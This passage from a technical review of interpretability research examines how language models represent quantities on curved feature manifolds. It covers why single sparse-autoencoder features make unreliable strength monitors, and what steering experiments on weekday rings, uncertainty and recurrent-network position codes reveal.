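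For each task they took the 20 dictionary features whose average activation varied most with the value. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve only rose or only fell, at least approximately. At the layer with the most selective features, the counts out of 20 were:

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B: selective | Gemma-2-2B: monotonic | Gemma-2-9B: selective | Gemma-2-9B: monotonic |
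|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Number magnitude | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A stronger activation could be read as "more of the quantity" only if the feature is monotonic, and monotonic features are a minority throughout. This is expected for a family like the character-count features, where only those at the two ends of the range can be monotonic. For magnitudes, Bassi and Tomar found no monotonic feature in any layer they examined, and the tuning curves were erratic instead of forming an orderly row of humps. A linear probe still recovered magnitude from held-out text with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 at the best layer of each model, so a quantity can be partly decodable even when no single feature works as a scale for it.

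The evidence that the bracket features measure depth is weak, even though they look the tidiest. Probes for bracket depth were at least 99 per cent accurate on their training data but 53 to 57 per cent accurate on held-out data, where chance is about 9 per cent. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the probes learned shortcuts based on particular bracket characters. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the vector for depth 0 differs. One principal component captures over 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a one-dimensional manifold, but a contrast between "no brackets open" and "some brackets open" could produce a similar figure. Several features that appear in more than one task respond mainly to the value zero, so they may detect the start of a structure rather than measure position within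 it.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's position along the three main directions for each quantity with the position of a token that had a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut the accuracy of the indentation probe from 0.93 to 0.43, while the same replacement along random directions made no difference. The test shows that the information the probe uses is concentrated in those three directions but, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model's own output depends on them.

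### How a dictionary divides up a curve

The number and width of the humps depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained small autoencoders on points from a plain circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). With 4, 8 and 24 dictionary features, the autoencoders spread their directions around the circle, and each feature responded to an arc. Autoencoders with more features had narrower arcs and a slightly lower training loss.

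Michaud and colleagues worried that large autoencoders might waste their capacity in this way, dividing common curves ever more finely and never learning rarer properties. They modelled the problem with two rates. The frequency of the i-th most common property falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a property falls as n^−β when the autoencoder spends n dictionary features on it. If β is larger than α, the number of properties that the dictionary covers grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as

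N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many properties. In a simulation where only the most common property was a manifold with a small β, and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million properties.

All the points on the circle had the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. They had probably learned a set of axes, with one feature for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. On a circle, that would mean four features with the activations

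max(0, ρ cos θ), max(0, −ρ cos θ), max(0, ρ sin θ), max(0, −ρ sin θ)

Variation in strength may therefore lead an autoencoder to learn a form from which strength is easy to recover, since the square root of the sum of the four squared activations is ρ. But each activation still depends on both value and strength, so a feature centred on Monday would again have an activation of 0.62 for a full-strength Tuesday.

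Michaud and colleagues think that real features vary in length, and they regard this result as the best argument that manifolds do not cause wasteful scaling. They leave the question open because they do not know the true frequencies or shapes. They also searched published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B for features with nearly identical directions, which they would expect if features crowded onto one curve, and found few. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. The check would miss coarser divisions, since neighbours evenly spaced around a flat circle reach 0.97 only when there are about 26 or more of them. The character-count study is somewhat reassuring, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges.

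*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines five types of autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. It describes three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features is active at every value and rebuilds the whole curve. In *shattering*, different features cover separate pieces. In *dilution*, many overlapping features respond at each value, and no small group rebuilds the curve.

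The researchers rebuilt each curve from a growing group of features, always adding the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising until the group had far more features than the curve has dimensions, so they conclude that these autoencoders dilute the curve across many features. Most of the autoencoders represent years with two kinds of features, one for the decade and one for the last digit. The activation of a last-digit feature rises and falls every ten years, so if a monitor used it to measure the strength of "year", the measured strength would vanish and return ten times in a century.

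The researchers also built synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and line segments. Sparse autoencoders captured these shapes best when about four features could be active at once. Lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution. A tuning curve therefore depends partly on the training settings, so two autoencoders can give different activations for the same value at the same strength.

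### A monitor that falls silent

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications and wants an alarm whenever the model represents an applicant's age. An engineer searches the dictionary, finds a feature, A, whose top examples all mention applicants' ages, and sets the alarm to go off when A's activation exceeds 0.5. Feature A peaks at age 45, and a neighbouring feature, B, peaks at 55.

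For simplicity, let the ages lie on an arc around the zero point, with the directions of A and B 60 degrees apart and 6 degrees to each year. Assume also that the two features rebuild the age vector exactly. An age at angle φ from A's direction, with strength ρ, then gives the activations

A = ρ sin(60° − φ) / sin 60° and B = ρ sin φ / sin 60°

| Applicant's age | Strength | Feature A | Feature B | Alarm |
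|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | On |
| 50 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | On |
| 52 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.77 | Off |
| 55 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Off |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 | Off |
| 45 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | Off |

When the applicant is 52 instead of 45, the alarm doesn't go off, although the application states the age just as plainly and the model represents it just as strongly. Feature A reads 0.36, but a weakly represented 45 would produce the same reading. From this feature's log alone, the engineer can't tell whether the model represents the applicant's age only weakly or the applicant is older.

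The top examples contributed to the mistake. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and on a curve those texts come from near the peak. An engineer who notices that the applicants are all in their mid-forties will choose an accurate but narrow label, while one who notices only the shared topic will choose "age", which is much broader than what the feature represents. The character-count researchers had this problem. Their top examples suggested dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks, and they could tell the features apart only after measuring them on synthetic text. For a feature that may lie on a curve, an engineer should vary the value while keeping the rest of the text constant, plot the tuning curve, and look at examples from the middle and bottom of the activation range.

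A threshold on feature A also means something different at each age. To set off the alarm, the strength must exceed 0.5 at age 45, 0.87 at 50 and 1.4 at 52. A lower threshold of 0.3 would detect a 52-year-old at full strength but still miss everyone aged 55. A threshold on a single feature works when the target is one value and the strength hardly varies, such as when the company only wants to know whether an application plainly gives an age in the mid-forties.

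Comparing activations between features is just as risky. At age 50, the "45" and "55" features both have an activation of 0.58 because together they represent one age at full strength, rather than two ages at a little over half strength each. Features can also differ in width. In the character-count family, the later humps are wider, so the same ten-character step changes an early feature's activation more than a late one's. Researchers also often divide each activation by the feature's own maximum, as the Anthropic team did, so two features with a value of 0.8 on this scale may add vectors of quite different lengths.

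### Reading the whole family

The engineer can repair the monitor by treating A and B as parts of one vector. Multiplying each activation by its feature's direction and adding the results gives the family's reconstruction of the age vector. Because the two directions overlap, its length is

strength = √(A² + B² + 2AB cos 60°)

This equals 1 for all four full-strength applicants, 0.62 for the weaker 50 and 0.36 for the weakest 45. As on the arc of years, the ratio of the two readings gives the value:

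B / A = sin φ / sin(60° − φ)

For the full-strength 52-year-old, the ratio is 2.17 and φ is 42 degrees, or seven years past 45. The weaker 50 has a ratio of 1, which puts it halfway between 45 and 55. An alarm that goes off when the length exceeds 0.5 now responds to age at any value between the two peaks, and the ratio can be logged alongside it. For a larger family, one computes the length from all the activations f and directions d:

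strength = √(sum over all pairs i, j of fᵢ fⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ))

Simpler combinations are less accurate. Between ages 45 and 50, the largest activation in the family falls from 1 to 0.58, while the sum of the activations rises from 1 to 1.15. A monitor that used either would report a change in strength when only the age had changed.

The family-level readout has several drawbacks, and the greatest is the difficulty of finding the family. If the engineer knows only A and B, an applicant aged 65 may register as having no age. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but features that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared five ways of grouping features, using the top three features for each of colours, weekdays and temperatures. Cosine similarity failed to separate the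 three families. Two measures based on which features are active together did best. One was the probability that one feature is active when another is. The other was an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pair of features a number J for how much they encourage or exclude each other after accounting for all the other features. Features that cover separate parts of a curve exclude each other, so a strongly negative J can reveal a family whose members are never all active at once.

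The test covered only nine features, and the researchers call such grouping after the fact "a workaround, not a solution". Features that respond to several variables make the groups less distinct. For example, if one of the age features also responds to years of experience, a text that mentions years of experience will increase the family's length even if it never mentions age.

With real encoders, the family's length can also differ from the strength. The example assumed that halving the age vector halves every activation. The encoder on the flat ring subtracts a constant, so a half-strength value activates no feature and the family's length is 0 instead of 0.5. Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each input, so a weak age can disappear because the rest of the application activates other features more strongly. The family's length measures the autoencoder's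 reconstruction. To measure the model's own vector, an engineer has to project the original activation onto the subspace that the family spans. That projection keeps the weak values, but it also includes interference from everything else in the subspace.

A different error occurs when the model represents several values at once. If it represents two applicants, aged 45 and 55, at the same token, A and B may both read 1. The length is then 1.73 and the ratio corresponds to age 50, so the log would show a single 50-year-old applicant. A family with narrower humps might show two separate peaks, but an engineer would have to look at the whole pattern of activations to notice them.

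Despite these costs, a family of features may be more stable across autoencoders than any single feature in it. The same researchers compared different autoencoders and found that individual features matched poorly, but the positions that the autoencoders assigned along a given curve agreed well. A threshold set on one feature will therefore probably need replacing whenever someone retrains the dictionary, while a readout of the whole family is more likely to keep working.

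### Regions instead of directions

Another response is to give up single directions as the basic unit. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. They use a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes an activation vector x in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖ z

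Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. The model then represents a curve as a chain of regions, and the value depends on both the vector's region and its position within that region. Shafran and colleagues trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B.

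The decomposition is easier to interpret than a long list of dictionary features because each activation has just two main parts, a centre and an offset. Shafran and colleagues calculated the interpretable share of each decomposition, weighting each part by its length. The average was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. These scores aren't fully comparable, because human annotators judged whether an offset placed a vector in a coherent local group, whereas a language model judged whether existing descriptions of dictionary features fitted the text. A region's centre is also an average of whole activation vectors and probably accounts for much of the total length, so one good label for the centre can raise the score considerably.

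Tests on the models' behaviour are more informative. One benchmark checks whether researchers can find and swap the part of an activation that holds a fact about an entity, such as its continent. In Gemma-2-2B, regions scored 85.7 on continents and sparse autoencoders 71.7. On a task involving the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list, they scored 80.2 and 64.9. When Shafran and colleagues used only the regions' centres, the scores for continent, country and language barely changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. Some variables are evidently encoded by the position within a region as well as by the choice of region. Steering Gemma-2-2B by moving activations towards the centres gave a median score roughly double that of autoencoder features, although prompting the model worked better still.

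Regions still need to be grouped. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20 per cent with all three. A monitor for emotion would have to cover the neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and so on, just as a monitor for age has to cover the whole family of age features.

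The method also has no number for strength. It computes a *responsibility*, the probability that a vector belongs to a given region. The responsibilities across all regions add up to 1, so they show how clearly a vector belongs to one region rather than another, although each can look like an intensity because it runs from 0 to 1. A vector on the border between two weekday regions might have a responsibility of 0.5 for each, even with the weekday at full strength. Weakening a Tuesday moves its vector away from the centre of the Tuesday region. Depending on where the other regions lie, the method may describe the result as an offset within the same region or assign it to a different one. Either way, it does not record that the vector represents the same day at lower strength.

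## Intervention experiments: whether angle carries value and length carries strength

Probes, dictionary features and regions describe where a model's activation vectors lie. To learn whether a model treats a vector's angle as a value and its length as a strength, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed and measure the effect on the output. Engels and colleagues ran an early such test with their grid of angles and radii. The day in the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, but the test left open whether angles that fall between those of two days correspond to anything, and what a shorter vector means.

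### Early and late in the day

In most of the plots by Engels and colleagues, the seven days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. If the ring represents time continuously, some texts should land between the corners. To test this, they ran Mistral 7B on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the top two principal components of the day names. Each day's "very early" version lay closer to the previous day, and its "very late" version closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

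Engels and colleagues measured these positions, but they did not move a vector part of the way from Monday to Tuesday to see whether the model then predicted a later hour. The shifts could also result from adding words before the day, whatever their meaning.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved vectors along whole curves. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the activation vector at the prompt's last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the vectors of all questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday. They then reduced these averages to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through them in order. The curve was closed for weekdays and months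 and open for letters and ages.

They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the model's probabilities for every possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. The output distributions for the seven days therefore also form a ring.

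To steer from one value to another, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They compared a path along the curve with a straight line between the same two ends. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the middle some unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer.

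They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the model's ordinary ones, using a distance between two probability distributions p and q:

d(p, q) = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. At each point on a path, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest point on the output curve, then added up these distances along the path. They also ran the test in reverse: they used numerical optimisation to search for activations that would produce a given path along the output curve, then calculated how well these activations matched the activation curve.

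| Quantity | Distance from ordinary outputs, along the curve | Distance from ordinary outputs, straight line | Match with activation curve (R²), optimised path | Match with activation curve (R²), straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Following the curve reduces the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average, with similar gains for ordinal and periodic variables. The age data usefully extend the earlier probe studies, which used only broad age groups or plots that distort lengths. Here the ages run from 10 to 100, and distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.999 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances between the same vectors. However, the optimised paths match the activation curve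 least well for ages.

The straight paths also change the length of the vector, although Wurgaft and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday lies halfway between the directions for Wednesday and Thursday, at 22 per cent of the normal radius. If length carries strength, the midpoint should represent a weak midweek value, and the model should give less total probability to weekdays. The rise of unrelated tokens near the middle of some paths fits this prediction. This evidence is weak because the experiment varies angle and length together, and the angle changes quickly near the centre.

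The transitions follow a smooth order partly because the researchers built the curve to run exactly through the average vector for each day, so a path from Monday to Thursday has to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Seven straight segments joining neighbouring days would pass through the same points and would probably produce much the same order. The experiment supports the arrangement of the days around the ring, but it can't show that the model ever uses the points between them.

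Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car driving out of a valley. The car's position is an ordinal variable, with a wall at one end and the goal near the other, but the network's vectors for these positions form a closed loop because it gives the wall and the goal similar vectors. A loop in activation space therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoded variable is periodic.

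### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, directly tested the space between the days in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did but intervened much earlier in the model. They changed the vector at the weekday in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and measured the effect at the final full stop, in layer 28 of Llama and Mistral. They avoided arithmetic questions in the main experiment because these push the model to output a weekday. In Llama, the seven day names receive 74 per cent of the next-token probability after an arithmetic question and 2 per cent after the ordinary sentences.

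Their target points have an angle and a radius:

p(u, r) = μ + r(σ(u) − μ)

Here μ is the average of the seven day vectors, σ(u) is the point at position u on the ring, and r is the radius, which is 0 at the centre and 1 on the ring. Steering a sentence about Monday meant adding p(u, r) to its activation and subtracting the average vector for Monday.

Equal steps around the ring hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days, so a full turn produced something like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew as the signal passed through the layers.

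Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity, or how much a tiny change in the layer 2 vector alters the layer 28 vector. They combined the effects of changes in all directions into one number, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and mapped it for radii from 0 to 1.6. Sensitivity was lowest in seven regions, one for each day, which extended outwards like spokes. Earlier research had found that networks tend to be less sensitive around the vectors that ordinary inputs produce. Gupta and colleagues therefore interpret the spokes as seven separate states, with little between them that the model uses.

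The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. These ratios compare sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

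The staircase is clear for movement around the ring, but the combined figure is only 12 per cent higher between the days in Llama, and there is almost no difference in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for unused space is therefore weaker than the evidence for steps. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes these regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark vectors that a model uses. The high sensitivity between the days might be specific to how they drew the curve.

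The steps could also come from the vocabulary, because there are seven weekday names and the logit of each peaks near its own day. To test this, the researchers removed the weekday names from the output by setting their logits to minus infinity. The signal became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained, so the weekday names account for only part of the pattern's size. The tokens that rose and fell most regularly with all seven days were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday names' vectors than those of random tokens were.

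A spoke is close to what the theory calls a ray, so this evidence suggests that the ring consists of seven rays rather than a continuous family. This may be specific to weekdays, which have only seven discrete values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour to later work, so their result does not show whether the curves for years or ages also have discrete steps.

### Why steering near the output looked smooth

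Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes where Gupta and colleagues found steps, mainly because the two groups steered at different layers. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions, steering at the weekday in layer 2 again gave steps, while steering at the end of the prompt in layer 28 gave a smooth response.

Few computations remain after layer 28, so a change in the vector passes almost directly into the logits. Suppose Monday's logit is 5 higher than Tuesday's at Monday's point on the curve and 5 lower at Tuesday's, and the difference changes evenly in between. If these two days are the only options, the probability of Monday is over 99 per cent at Monday's point, 92 per cent a quarter of the way to Tuesday's, and 50 per cent halfway. This gradual change comes from the arithmetic that turns logits into probabilities, and it would occur even if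 no ordinary text ever produced a vector halfway between the two days.

After a change in layer 2, by contrast, the later layers can shrink small differences near a day and magnify differences between days. Gupta and colleagues note that the steps get sharper with more layers between the intervention and the measurement.

The two experiments also steer different representations. The token for the starting day represents that day, whereas the last token of the prompt comes to represent the answer. In Llama, steering at the starting day gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but never did so from about layer 22. Steering at the last token did not work until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83 per cent by layer 31. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the model does the addition at around layer 18. The smooth ring therefore represents nearly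 finished answers, and at a point between two days the model divides its probability between them.

### Where the model keeps the hour

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 3pm on Monday", covering 22 clock hours and all seven days, and examined the activations at the weekday. The first principal component mostly separated the hours, and the ring of days lay in the plane of the second and third. Almost all (99.8 per cent) of the variation among the average vectors for the different hours lay outside that plane, although time of day is the obvious candidate for what the space between two days could represent.

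Within the plane, earlier hours moved the vector towards the previous day and later hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift for any clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If the ring recorded time continuously, with noon at the middle of each day, midnight would lie about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vector about as much as the hours did.

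The researchers then tested whether the small shift affects what the model predicts. They used sentences that break off before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a clock time. They steered the vector at the weekday in three directions, always by the same distance:

- Moving halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.
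- Moving in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours.
- Moving along the part of the "late minus early" difference that lies off the ring made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

The model therefore represents the time of day at the weekday token, but in a separate direction. A single direction may suit it well because, although hours repeat from one day to the next, within a named day they run from an earliest to a latest, like an ordinal variable.

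A small deviation in angle on the ring is therefore not a more precise measurement of time. If an engineer reads 6 degrees past Monday as "Monday afternoon", the 6 degrees could reflect the weather instead of the time of day.

### Uncertainty between two days

The space between Monday and Tuesday could instead represent doubt about which day is right. A model might average the vectors for both days, which would move the angle to the middle. Or it might keep one day's angle and shorten the vector, as the intensity-as-scaling hypothesis predicts.

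To compare these possibilities, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording had five levels, from always on one day and never on the other, to an even split, to the reverse. The two days in each sentence were one, two or three days apart. The researchers read the activation at the final full stop in layer 28 of Llama and measured its angle and radius relative to the ring.

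At the even split, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than in the always–never sentences. For days two apart, the average fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The angle stayed about a fifth of a day's spacing from the nearest spoke in both cases. As the wording shifted towards the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outwards again.

On an ideal circle, the average of two day vectors would point midway between them. It would be 10 per cent shorter than either vector for neighbouring days, 38 per cent shorter for days two apart and 78 per cent shorter for days three apart. The measured vectors instead stayed near the spokes and shortened by roughly a quarter. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two groups, one along each day's spoke. For neighbouring days, the spokes were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly.

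This is the best evidence so far that length behaves like confidence in a feature on a ring, an idea that the character-count researchers proposed for their curve but did not test. The match is only partial. If radius were proportional to the probability of a day, it would halve between certainty and an even split, but it fell by much less. Even "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" had an average radius of little more than half the ring's, so a relative radius of 0.56 does not mean 56 per cent confidence.

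"Usually" and "sometimes" describe how often a flight leaves on each day, which isn't the same as doubt about a single flight. The researchers therefore tried five other kinds of wording, including "perhaps", stated odds and percentages. In every case, the vectors moved closer to the centre as uncertainty increased. But the vectors for sentences with odds or percentages lay closer to the centre overall than those for sentences with verbal expressions, so the same confidence expressed in different words can produce different lengths.

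An even split is also a problem for a monitor that logs one angle and one length. Each activation tends to lie near one of the two spokes, so the log would show a somewhat weaker Monday or a somewhat weaker Tuesday, even though the sentence mentions both equally. The shorter length would indicate some doubt but not which other day was a candidate.

All these sentences name two days, so they don't replace the simpler comparison of "might be on Tuesday" with "is on Tuesday". They also don't show that the model uses the length. The sensitivity map covers many radii, but it measures how much later activations change, not whether the model becomes less sure of the day.

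### A centre that moves with the context

To test whether the ring's centre stays in place from one text to another, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 passages from web pages, with each passage 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799.

Activations for the same day were widely scattered in this plane. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Taken alone, this scatter would suggest that activations from ordinary text fill the gaps between the days.

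The researchers then replaced the final weekday in every passage with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text. They averaged the seven activations for each passage and subtracted that average from each one, which removes any shift that affects all the days equally. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters, one for each day. The preceding text had mostly moved the whole ring sideways, with little rotation.

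If the shared shift and the remaining scatter are independent, the typical shift is √(0.65² − 0.23²), or about 0.61 radii. Suppose a researcher measures from the ring's average centre when the actual centre has moved by that amount. A full-strength Monday then seems to have these lengths and angles:

| Direction in which the centre has moved | Apparent length | Apparent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Monday | 1.61 | 0° |
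| Away from Monday | 0.39 | 0° |
| At right angles, on Tuesday's side | 1.17 | 31° |

In the last case, the angle exceeds the halfway point of 25.7 degrees, so the nearest day is Tuesday. These errors are much larger than the effect of uncertainty, which shortened the vector by 0.13 radii for days that are two apart. The comparison is rough because the two experiments took their measurements at different tokens. Still, a threshold on length measured from a fixed centre would probably respond more to the kind of text than to the model's confidence.

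The moving centre does not easily explain the result on uncertainty. The sentences covered every pair of days, so if "sometimes" only pushed the ring in one direction, it would lengthen the vectors for some days and shorten those for others, and the effects would largely cancel in the average. However, a phrase that shrank the whole ring could explain the result, and the web passages show that context scales the ring as well as moving it. Even after correcting for the centre, the vector for the same day at the same strength could therefore have different lengths in two texts.

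A researcher can find the centre for a given text by swapping in each of the other six days, which means running the model seven times. When the model works out a day that the text never names, there is no word to swap, and the researcher would have to estimate the centre from similar passages.

Length also depends on which token is read. In the web passages, the ring was clearest at the weekday itself. At later tokens, its radius shrank to roughly a tenth of that size, and the day became hard to decode. A monitor that reads the vector a few tokens late could therefore report that Monday is nearly absent just after the text has named it.

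### Uncertainty as a position on another curve

A model can represent how widely a quantity varies by position, just as it represents the quantity itself, so doubt about the quantity does not have to shorten the vector. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that produced the list.

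A normal distribution has a mean and a standard deviation, which measures its spread. Sarfati and colleagues first varied the mean from 300 to 700 while holding the standard deviation at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 while holding the mean at 500. Each set of activations formed a smooth, bent curve, and the two curves were at right angles. Spread is therefore a value with its own curve here, and there is no reason to expect length along the mean's curve to reveal it.

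Sarfati and colleagues steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the output's spread had grown well beyond 100 by the time its mean reached 500. Following the curve instead also moved the mean to 500, but kept the spread close to its original value. An equal blend of the two end distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224, so the straight path may give something closer to "either 300 or 700" than to "about 500". The intervention was in the last layer, so the smoothness of the change has the same possible explanation as in the late-layer experiments on weekdays.

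The spread in this experiment partly reflects variation in the data, and a model could be fully confident that the numbers in a list vary widely. The model's own uncertainty appeared more clearly when the researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The spread of the predictions therefore seems to reflect both temporary uncertainty and variation in the data.

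Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations of mean and spread by adding the corresponding positions on the two curves, so the zero point for measuring one quantity may depend on the other. Their evidence comes only from lists of numbers, where the right distribution is known, and it may not carry over to doubt expressed in ordinary language.

### When length says which position

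Length carries identity most clearly in the small recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, which store a token's position as a magnitude. Their task was to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

Suppose that tokens A and B have directions a and b, and that the network stores the first position at a scale of 1 and the second at 0.1. The possible memories include

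A then B: a + 0.1b

B then A: 0.1a + b

A then A: 1.1a

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution. That token becomes the next input, which lets the network subtract its contribution, leaving the next token's contribution as the largest. This is called an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer at a time.

One experiment tested this idea by replacing a token in the stored memory. The replacement was made by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for the position. This changed the sequence as intended 83 per cent of the time with 48 hidden units and 87 per cent with 64. Interventions based on finding a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. A linear probe and a small neural network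 also failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token after another worked almost perfectly.

If a researcher cut the contribution of A from 1 to 0.1 in such a network, A would move from the first position to the second without becoming less present or less certain. A monitor that treated magnitude as strength would also report later tokens in every sequence as weaker than earlier ones.

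The scaled replacement also worked in networks with 512 and 1,024 units, which do have a separate linear subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network stores position as magnitude. The evidence for the smallest networks is that the scaled replacement worked and the linear interventions failed. At 128 units, linear replacement almost never worked for single positions but worked 54 per cent of the time for pairs.

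This code suits a task in which the network retrieves its memory in a fixed order, but it would work poorly for items that a model needs to retrieve in an arbitrary order. The researchers tested only recurrent networks, but they suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because large language models also have to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions.
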